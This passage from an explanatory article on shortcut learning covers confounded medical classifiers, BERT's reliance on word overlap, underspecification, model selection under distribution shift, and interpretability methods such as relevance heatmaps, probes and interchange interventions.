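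In cancer research, the shortcut may be a real property of the tumour. Some models predict molecular biomarkers from microscope images, as a cheaper substitute for laboratory tests. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that biomarkers tend to occur together and with clinical features, and that models learn their combined effects. A model's accuracy on one biomarker therefore varied substantially with the status of the others. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, Fayyaz Minhas, one of the researchers, compares this to judging a restaurant by the length of its queue.

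Sometimes the simplest test for a shortcut is to remove what the model is supposed to examine. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites certain models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays just as well when the lungs were covered. It also cites a classifier that identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of a well-known set of speech recordings.

### Word overlap

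Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 84% on MNLI, a standard test of this task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that BERT and similar models relied on word overlap, answering "implied" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it.

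The HANS test checks whether a model judges that a hypothesis follows from a premise just because the two share words. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but it follows in only half of the examples. It doesn't follow, for instance, when the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors". All four models tested did well when the hypothesis followed, but when it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs like the one about the doctors. People also found HANS fairly hard, and online workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they probably weren't relying on shared words.

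BERT was able to use word order. Other research had shown that it could keep track of subjects and objects, and McCoy and colleagues thought the training data did too little to encourage the use of this ability. When they added 30,000 training examples similar to those in HANS, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. A developer comparing the two versions on MNLI would have seen almost no difference, even though only the second handled swapped sentences.

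BERT still has this weakness after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports average scores of about 1% to 10% on the three kinds of HANS example where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Among the debiasing methods that kept BERT's ability to recognise real implications, the best raised these scores to between 19% and 55%.

Larger language models do much better. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4o eight worked examples from an ordinary inference dataset. It scored 91% on that dataset and 88% on HANS. The overlap rule gives the wrong answer on half of HANS, so GPT-4o must have been right on at least three quarters of those examples. However, HANS had been public for years, so some of it may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

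The result was worse on a related task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. GPT-4o scored 84% on ordinary question pairs but 65% on PAWS, a test made of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped almost as much, from 83% to 65%. An obvious possible explanation is that the models relied on word overlap, but PAWS may also be harder for other reasons. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models now.

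This regularity still appears in new data. Even after filtering, the "implied" examples in *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, have the most word overlap. A rule that uses only overlap scores about 54% on the normal version and 40% on a harder one, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers.

### One foundation model, many applications

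The models so far learned their shortcuts from labelled examples of a task or from playing for a score. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has already learned general-purpose representations of images or text, and train a small classifier on top of it. Foundation models are often trained without labels for any particular task, which is called unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports shortcuts in these models too. If a foundation model's representations depend on an irrelevant feature, every classifier built on them may inherit the problem.

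One medical example used PubMedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and their captions. A COVID-19 classifier trained on its representations had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. All of the NIH X-rays in the test were negative, and the classifier got every one right. On X-rays from the other source, a public GitHub collection with both positive and negative cases, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negatives (10 of 25 patients). The exact rate is uncertain with so few patients, but it is far too high for a diagnostic tool.

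Kauffmann and colleagues used heatmaps that show which parts of two pictures make a model represent them as similar. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, those parts were written annotations on the images. The researchers attribute the false alarms to PubMedCLIP's representations. The classifier's own training data must also have contributed, since 2,552 of its 2,720 negative X-rays came from the NIH and all of its positive ones came from GitHub.

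A cleaner test used ordinary photographs and three general-purpose models: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, then changed the test pictures so that a suspected cue no longer helped. They put a logo on every truck picture. They kept only the fish pictures with people in them and rebalanced the fish classes.

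| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP scored highest on both original tests, and the supervised network scored highest on both changed ones, although the differences on fish were small.

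Kauffmann and colleagues explain the shortcuts mainly by inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some features over others. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing or a recognisable face in a picture often helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle of the picture tends to appear in both, so the model can match the crops without learning anything about the fish the person is holding. This would explain why CLIP was sensitive to logos and the other two weren't. However, CLIP also learned from different data, including the captions, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of method and data.

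Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector for manufacturing defects that compares a picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of good products and flags it if the difference is too large. On the five product types they studied, it had an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed defects and false alarms) of 0.92. But the detector adds up squared pixel differences across the whole picture, so fine-grained background noise raised the total along with the actual defect. When they switched to better resizing software, which smooths out such noise, the totals fell and more defective products passed inspection. F1 dropped to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, even though the picture quality had improved.

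They repaired the models by targeting the cues they had found. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text brought its accuracy on trucks with logos back to 85.0%. Blurring pictures before they reached the defect detector brought its F1 to 0.93 with the new resizing software. They chose the five product types out of 15 because the simple detector did well on them, so the results don't show how often such detectors fail in general.

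### How common are shortcuts?

Researchers wrote about these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how common shortcut reliance is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that Clever Hans predictors "commonly occur" in safety-critical medical tasks, but it supports this by citing individual examples, including the pneumonia study. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* mentions a systematic review, from a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. That suggests the problem was widespread in one rushed field, but it doesn't give a rate.

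*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* comes closer to measuring prevalence. It tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. COVIDx, assembled by computer scientists, contained both shortcuts, while the three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither. This result doesn't show how often models in general rely on shortcuts, because the study chose four datasets and looked for only two cues. A collection without these shortcuts can also become a problem when a developer combines it with another. DeGrave and colleagues paired positive Spanish X-rays from BIMCV, one of the three clean collections, with negative ones from elsewhere, and the networks they trained on that combination still failed at new hospitals.

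## Why can held-out accuracy miss a faulty mechanism, and which behavioural tests catch it?

Held-out accuracy can miss a faulty mechanism for two reasons. Sometimes the shortcut predicts the available data better than a sound rule does, as the landscape did for cows and camels, so selecting for held-out accuracy favours the wrong candidate. In other cases the two predict the data equally well, so held-out accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them.

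### Many models, one score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the second situation underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The one the developer gets then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that typically fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

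Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. Suppose one forecaster uses β = 0.4 and D = 5, and another uses β = 0.3 and D = 10. Both get a growth rate of 0.2 per day, with cases doubling about every three and a half days, so their forecasts fit the first weeks equally well. But the first forecast has infections peaking at about 15% of the population at once, and the second at about 30%.

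To look for the same problem in a real image classifier, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet photographs, varying only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Validation accuracy did little to predict which copies would handle pixelation best, so a developer who picked the top scorer would have been choosing more or less at random in that respect.

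However, most of the accuracy loss from pixelation was common to all 50 copies, so choosing a different copy would not have avoided it. The spread between copies also depended on the kind of change. Altering the brightness instead gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

A spread in scores doesn't show that the copies use different mechanisms. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found better evidence for that in 100 copies of BERT trained on MNLI, the sentence-inference task from the previous section. Again only the seed differed. For each pair of copies, with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they built a series of blends,

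$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and measured the loss of each blend on MNLI. If the loss stays low all the way from one copy to the other, the two sit in the same basin of the loss surface, which is the landscape formed by plotting loss against every possible setting of the weights. If the loss rises in between, a ridge separates them.

The copies fell into two basins, one with only 12 copies. Juneja and colleagues then tested both groups on the HANS examples where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

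| Average accuracy (%) | MNLI validation | HANS, overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Larger basin | 84.4 | 30.1 |
| Smaller basin | 83.9 | 9.6 |

Copies in the smaller basin behaved as if word order didn't matter. Those in the larger basin accounted for grammar but tended to use another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any clause inside it. So neither group had really learned the task, and even 30% is worse than guessing.

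The half-point gap on MNLI was 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger basin, so choosing the top scorer would usually have produced a copy from the better group. The clearest tie came from a grammar task, where one copy out of 48 was separate from the rest. It matched the others on familiar material and beat them on sentences from other linguistics papers, although a single copy is weak evidence. Juneja and colleagues also found no clear basins in RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained for longer, so such a clear split may not be typical.

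### Rank transfer

Someone choosing between candidates needs to know whether the best one on validation data will also be the best in deployment. Rank transfer is how well the order of candidates carries over from one to the other. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ candidates without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. With four candidates it simplifies to $1 - \sum d_i^2/10$.

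Suppose a developer compares four candidates and then deploys them in two different places.

| Accuracy (%) | Validation | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 75 | 60 |
| Q | 93 | 73 | 77 |
| R | 92 | 72 | 80 |
| S | 90 | 70 | 73 |
| Average | 92.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Candidates lose 20 points on average in both places. In the first, every candidate loses exactly 20, so the order stays the same and ρ is 1. The developer who chose P gets only 75%, but no other candidate would have done better. In the second, P, Q, R and S rank 4, 2, 1 and 3. These ranks differ from their validation ranks by 3, 0, 2 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so ρ is −0.4. Choosing P now gives the developer a score 20 points lower than choosing R would.

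Rank correlation depends on the order of all the candidates, but a developer usually deploys only one. If P had stayed on top and the other three had reversed their order, ρ would have been 0.2, but the choice would still have been right. So regret, the accuracy lost by the choice, is worth reporting alongside ρ.

The rank correlation ρ was −1 for Zech and colleagues' five pneumonia networks, whose order reversed at Indiana, though the test was small. D'Amour and colleagues had a larger sample of 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each predictor used one variant to represent each cluster, and the predictors differed in which one they used. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants in a medical database. The rank correlation between their performance on British and non-British participants was 0.135, barely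 better than no relation. The predictor that used the standard method for picking variants did slightly better than the others on the British data but had no advantage on the rest.

### When the order carries over

There is also a lot of evidence for selecting models by validation accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. With both axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line's R² was 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For models tested on satellite images from later years and scored on the worst region, it was 0.984. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data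 moved it along the line.

Accuracy usually dropped, which is the harmless kind of shift from the first place in the example. This was true even for camera-trap pictures from new locations, where background is an obvious potential shortcut, although the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for the others.

These results are compatible with those from the 50 copies of ResNet-50. Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models range from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, so their accuracies differ widely and a deviation of a point or two hardly affects the correlation. The 50 copies differ by around a tenth of a point, so the same deviation can reorder them completely. Validation accuracy is therefore a decent guide when one candidate is clearly ahead, but a poor one for choosing among the last few, which is when developers tend to rely on it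 most.

Even testing a wide range of models doesn't guarantee a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found none in Camelyon17, where models detect breast cancer in tissue images and are tested on images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The variation persisted when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, but training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it.

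Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can also be negatively correlated. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model has to use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. That may reduce accuracy only slightly on familiar data, but it can cause large errors when those features change. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers, and found that shortcut features can produce the same effect.

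There is now evidence of this on ordinary business data. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight real tasks, including predicting flight delays and cooking times, with up to about ten million examples. They chose settings and stopping points using validation data either from the training period or from conditions like those of the final test, which for most tasks meant a later period. The choice of validation data made little difference with small training sets but could matter more with larger ones. From about a million examples, models chosen on training-period validation data sometimes kept improving on that data while getting worse on the later test. The effect was strongest for simple neural networks on three of the tasks, and milder for a method based on decision trees.

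Some methods predict a candidate's out-of-distribution accuracy without labels, for instance from its confidence on the new inputs, but they are least useful when a developer would be worried about shortcuts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and reports that they fail when a strong spurious correlation ties groups in the data to the categories. Running five of the methods within single categories, which removes that correlation, gave average rank correlations between about 0.64 and 0.79.

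### Selection rules that use only the training domains

Domain generalisation is the study of how to train a model on several domains, such as different hospitals or drawing styles, so that it works on one it wasn't trained on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* to test such methods under equal conditions. Careful ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods across seven datasets. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model, because its users must still choose settings without seeing the new domain.

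DomainBed has three selection rules. The first pools held-out examples from all the training domains. The second trains a model on all but one of the training domains and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. The third, oracle selection, uses data from the test domain, which a developer normally doesn't have, to show how much better the choice could have been.

Selecting models by accuracy on left-out domains may not work better than selecting by pooled accuracy, even though it resembles deployment more closely. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) studied two image collections and then fixed a rule: shortlist the best 16 of 64 configurations by pooled accuracy, then take the one with the highest average accuracy across left-out domains after subtracting a penalty for unevenness. On 14 new domains from two other collections, the rule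 gained an average of 0.097 points over plain pooling (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960), winning in five domains and losing in nine. On the training domains, every configuration it picked had scored at least as well on the left-out-domain measure as the one chosen by pooling, but that advantage didn't carry over. Results in individual domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3, so the choice of rule made a much larger difference in some domains than the small average suggests.

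In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a different kind of shift. They trained more than 5,000 vision models and tested them on unseen combinations of familiar properties, such as a green apple for a model that has seen yellow apples and green bananas. Selection measures designed for such combinations did no better than ordinary in-distribution validation.

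In-distribution validation is still hard to beat with the same data, but it can miss better models among the saved checkpoints. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from phone sensors. Selecting checkpoints on the training domains recovered only 53% of the gain available from oracle selection when the test data came from a different dataset, and 26% when the phone was on a different part of the body.

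These newer studies broadly support DomainBed's conclusions. Napoli and Borin found that alternative training objectives rarely beat ordinary training consistently, although changes to the network's design helped more and combinations of changes often helped further. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HAROOD*, compared 16 methods on sensor data and found no overall winner. Oracle selection added nearly two points of accuracy but left the ranking of the methods largely unchanged. A poor selection rule may therefore matter little to a researcher comparing methods, but still leave a developer who has to ship one model with a less accurate one.

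### Four behavioural tests

A developer who suspects a shortcut can test for it without looking inside the model. The tests differ mainly in what the developer has to know first.

A contrast set consists of pairs of inputs in which only the feature that decides the right answer changes. For the animal photographs, an editor would replace the cow with a camel and leave the pasture, the fence and any watermark alone. A classifier that relies on any of those will answer "cow" both times. The sentence pair about the doctors and the lawyer works similarly, because swapping the two nouns changes the meaning but keeps all the words. A pair should count as correct only if both answers are right, since a classifier that always says "cow" gets half the pictures right but none of the pairs.

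To build a contrast set, the developer must know what makes an answer correct and be able to change it cleanly. A big advantage is that the developer doesn't have to guess the shortcut beforehand. But the developer can't tell from a failure which cue was responsible, and clumsy editing can add a new cue, such as an outline around the pasted camel.

The reverse test changes only the suspected cue and leaves the right answer the same. Pasting the source tag onto a sports car and swapping the markers on X-rays were tests of this kind. These tests need no new labels, but the developer must already suspect a particular cue.

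D'Amour and colleagues used such a test on 100 copies of BERT trained to rate how similar two sentences are. For each of several professions, they compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A model that ignores sex should give both pairs the same rating. The copies did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the correlation between each copy's sex bias for a profession and the share of women working in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who wanted to avoid the stereotype could have used this test to choose between copies that looked the same on validation data.

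Passing a behavioural test shows only that the model doesn't rely on the cue that was tested. For instance, covering the metal token on Zech and colleagues' X-rays would have left the other signs of the hospital in place.

A cue may also be impossible to edit out because it is part of the object. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained vision models to judge whether two objects are identical. Some models trained on coloured, textured shapes scored 100% on new shapes of that kind but only 50%, the chance level, on black squiggles. Squiggles have no colour or texture, so these models had probably been comparing colour and texture rather than outlines. Models trained on squiggles instead averaged nearly 98% across the other three kinds of object, although one of the five training runs, which differed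 only in their seeds, did substantially worse.

Worst-group accuracy divides the validation data into groups and scores each candidate by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In the cow example, the groups are the 950 photographs whose background matches the animal and the 50 whose background doesn't. The background classifier is right on 95% of all the photographs but 0% of its worst group. The shape classifier is right on about 93% of each group, so worst-group accuracy selects it, even though overall accuracy on the same photographs favoured the background classifier.

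This requires someone to know which attribute matters and to label it on every validation example. Group labels help on Waterbirds, a standard test made of pictures of land birds and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that ordinary training gives a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on it, and that rebalancing the training data with the true group labels raises this to 85.8%. Kumar's method reaches 80.8% without any group labels. It guesses which examples go against the shortcut by slightly disturbing each input and checking whether the trained model changes its answer. Kumar notes that earlier methods of this kind usually still needed labelled groups to decide when in training to intervene.

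Small groups also make the score unreliable. If the smallest group has ten photographs, one photograph changes a candidate's score by ten points, and the top-scoring of many candidates may rank first by chance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes this problem with average group accuracy, a related measure that weights every group equally. Validation scores considerably overestimated the corrected models' test performance, and in one case the setting that did best on validation data did not do best on the test data.

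Finally, the developer can collect validation data from the place where the model will be used. This requires access to that place and correct labels for the data, but no theory about shortcuts. In experiments by Rubachev and colleagues, candidates chosen this way generally held steady or improved as the training data grew. In a follow-up with stronger shifts, 5,000 matched examples worked about as well as 40,000 for selecting a neural network.

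A behavioural test has to closely match the conditions in which the model will be used. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using photographs from four types of camera. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (how well a model's stated confidence agrees with how often it is right) on all four types, but their calibration differed noticeably on a fifth. Dividing the validation data by camera type would not have revealed this difference, because the data included no photographs from the fifth type.

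### Would better test data be enough?

If two mechanisms differ in a way that affects reliability, they must give different answers to some input. Better test data could therefore tell them apart, but the revealing input can be difficult to obtain, so a developer may still have reason to look inside the model. Mechanisms can also differ in legitimacy or in how they explain an answer, even if they give the same answer to every input.

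The amount of labelling required is the easiest of the obstacles to reduce. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pool of unlabelled inputs from the place of use and the candidates' answers to them. The method combines those answers into a first estimate of the truth, then repeatedly asks a person to label the input expected to help most in identifying the best candidate. Across 26 selection tasks, it found a candidate within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. A developer with access to such a pool should probably try this before anything more elaborate. If most candidates share a shortcut, though, the first estimate will favour them until the labels correct it.

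Careful labelling can't reveal a failure if the pool doesn't contain an input that triggers it. If a candidate fails on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a failure, and the developer would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance. Labelling that many medical scans would take a lot of doctors' time, yet a rare failure may be fatal. No sample can include inputs that don't exist yet, such as photographs from a camera that nobody has built.

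The inputs that reveal a fault can also differ between candidate models. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified kind of network mathematically and showed that a small, well-chosen shift in the inputs can triple one network's error while hardly affecting another trained the same way and just as accurate on ordinary data. A test set designed to expose the fault in an earlier model may therefore miss the fault in a later one.

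Developers often don't know what to look for. Lapuschkin and colleagues could easily test whether an aeroplane classifier relied on padding once they had evidence from heatmaps. The behavioural test settled the matter, but they needed that evidence about the mechanism to know which input to try.

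## How can a mechanism be examined from inside the model, and how reliable is the result?

Attribution, the family of methods behind Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, which can give a developer good reason to suspect that the model relies on a particular cue. Probes test whether a model's activations, the values it computes between input and output, contain some piece of information. Interventions change the activations and measure the effect on the output, so they can support the stronger claim that the model uses the information. None of these methods is reliable enough for a developer to reject a candidate on a single result.

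### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the score a network gives to a class, such as "horse", and passes it backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. The pixels' shares have to add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the score for picture $x$ and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$.

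At each layer, the method divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in the simplest version in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose a neuron receives a value of 2 through a connection with weight 3, and a value of 1 through a connection with weight 4. The contributions are 6 and 4, so if the neuron's relevance is 10, the first input gets 6 and the second gets 4. (Practical versions adjust this rule to cope with biases and negative contributions.)

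Gradient heatmaps instead measure how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. In the example, the gradients are 3 and 4, so the second input ranks higher even though the first contributed more. Two heatmaps of the same picture can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

A heatmap covers only one picture, and nobody wants to inspect thousands. Spectral Relevance Analysis, also from Lapuschkin and colleagues, groups them automatically:

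1. Compute a heatmap for every picture that belongs to a class, and shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
2. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others, and link similar ones in a graph.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. If the heatmaps form four well-separated groups, about four eigenvalues will be close to zero, with a jump before the next one.
4. Look at a few pictures from each group and decide what they have in common.

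For the older classifier's horse pictures, this produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags on upright pictures, and source tags on wide pictures. The tag presumably formed two groups because it ends up in different places in upright and wide pictures once they have the same shape. For the neural network's aeroplane pictures, large jumps between eigenvalues led the researchers to the padding.

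The software can't identify which group is a shortcut, so a person still has to judge that hurdles are a poor reason to answer "horse". It also compares heatmaps by position, so it will probably do worse with a cue that appears in a different place each time.

### Heatmaps that don't depend on the model

Some methods would produce a convincing heatmap of a horse whatever the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed checking for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmaps hardly change, they can't reveal much about what the network learned. A companion test retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the tests showed that two popular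 methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced heatmaps that didn't depend on the network's weights or its training data.

That verdict may be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the pictures used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A photograph with a single object in the middle may be a poor test, since there is little else to highlight. Developers should run the check on their own data and treat a pass as a minimum requirement.

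In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone detect a shortcut they don't already suspect. They planted one by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. They counted a model as reliant on this cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%. Then they compared the explanations for the two kinds of model.

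Attribution could reveal a tag or stripes when the tester knew the cue and used pictures that contained it, but it was less effective for blur. It also highlighted the cue for models that didn't rely on it. When the pictures didn't contain the cue, attribution couldn't conclusively distinguish models that relied on the cue from normal ones.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw heatmaps, some other kinds of explanation, and some only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't heard about possible shortcuts. Among those who had, only concept activation helped, and only with visible cues. This method measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses, such as stripes.

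Lapuschkin and colleagues, however, found both the tag and the padding without suspecting either. Their pictures contained the cues, and a heatmap can only highlight what is in the picture. They also clustered many heatmaps made with relevance propagation, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested neither technique. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown. For now, a developer has the best chance of finding such a shortcut with a large and varied set of pictures, and should confirm any suspicion by editing the cue.

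### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To find out whether a pneumonia network represents the hospital an X-ray came from, a researcher would run the network on X-rays from two hospitals and record the activations at one layer. The researcher would then train the probe to predict the hospital using the activations from most of the X-rays, and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the layer contains information about the hospital.

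A successful probe for the hospital would not show that the network uses this information. Suppose the last layer has two neurons, $o$ for cloudiness in the lungs and $h$ for the hospital, and the pneumonia score is $5o + 0h$. A probe could predict the hospital perfectly from $h$, but changing $h$ would never change the score. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) include probing among the methods that only observe a model. The explanations these methods produce often come with no guarantee of matching the model's actual mechanism.

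A probe that fails is also hard to interpret. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A more powerful probe might find these concepts, but it might also compute the hospital from details that the network never combined. One useful control is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the network learned.

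Concept activation, unlike a probe, connects information in the activations to the model's output. It finds a direction in the activations that separates, say, striped pictures from others, and calculates whether a small move in that direction would raise the score for a class. This connection to the output may be why the method helped some participants in the study with planted shortcuts. But the calculation covers only tiny changes, and someone has to choose which concept to test beforehand.

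### Removing a component

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes or neutralises a component and measures the change in the model's output. The researcher can set the component's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Nanda and colleagues used ablation when they deleted frequencies from the network that adds by rotation.

A drop in accuracy after a component is removed suggests that the model needed it, although setting a value to zero can also disrupt later layers that never received a zero there in training. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still have been using the component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that when researchers removed important attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words), backup heads increased their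 contribution to compensate. A developer who removes a suspected shortcut and sees no effect therefore can't be sure that the model wasn't using it.

### A question about prices

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines an interchange intervention as running the model on a base input while setting some of its internal variables to the values they would have had for a different input, called the source. This lets a researcher test a specific account of what those values represent.

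Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. They considered four algorithms it might be using. One checks the lower limit as a separate step, and another checks both limits separately. A third measures how far the price is from the midpoint of the range. The last treats the whole range as a single value. All four always give the right answer, so no number of ordinary questions could show which one Alpaca uses.

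Suppose the range is $1.30 to $8.55, and the hypothesis is that Alpaca checks both limits. The price is $9.50 in the base input and $1.00 in the source input.

| | Above $1.30? | Below $8.55? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $9.50 | yes | no | No |
| Source, $1.00 | no | yes | No |
| Base, with "below $8.55" from the source | yes | yes | Yes |

The researcher runs Alpaca on the source and records the activations that supposedly hold the result of the upper-limit check. The researcher then runs Alpaca on the base, replaces the same activations with the recorded ones, and lets the run finish. If the hypothesis is right, Alpaca will now output yes for a price of $9.50. This is a demanding prediction because the correct answer to both original questions is no, so simply carrying over the source's answer would also produce no. Under the midpoint algorithm, swapping the midpoint would change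 nothing, since both questions have the same range.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model and the hypothesised algorithm give the same answer. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{Z \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = A_{Z \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\big].$$

$M$ is the model, $A$ is the algorithm, and $Z \leftarrow s_i$ means that $Z$ takes its value from the source. In the model, this means swapping the activations that represent $Z$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so 86 matches in 100 swaps give 0.86.

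The right activations are hard to find because a model can spread one value over many neurons. Each layer of Alpaca has 4,096 activations at each position in the text. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation of this 4,096-dimensional space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates would reproduce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. They compared the result with a random rotation.

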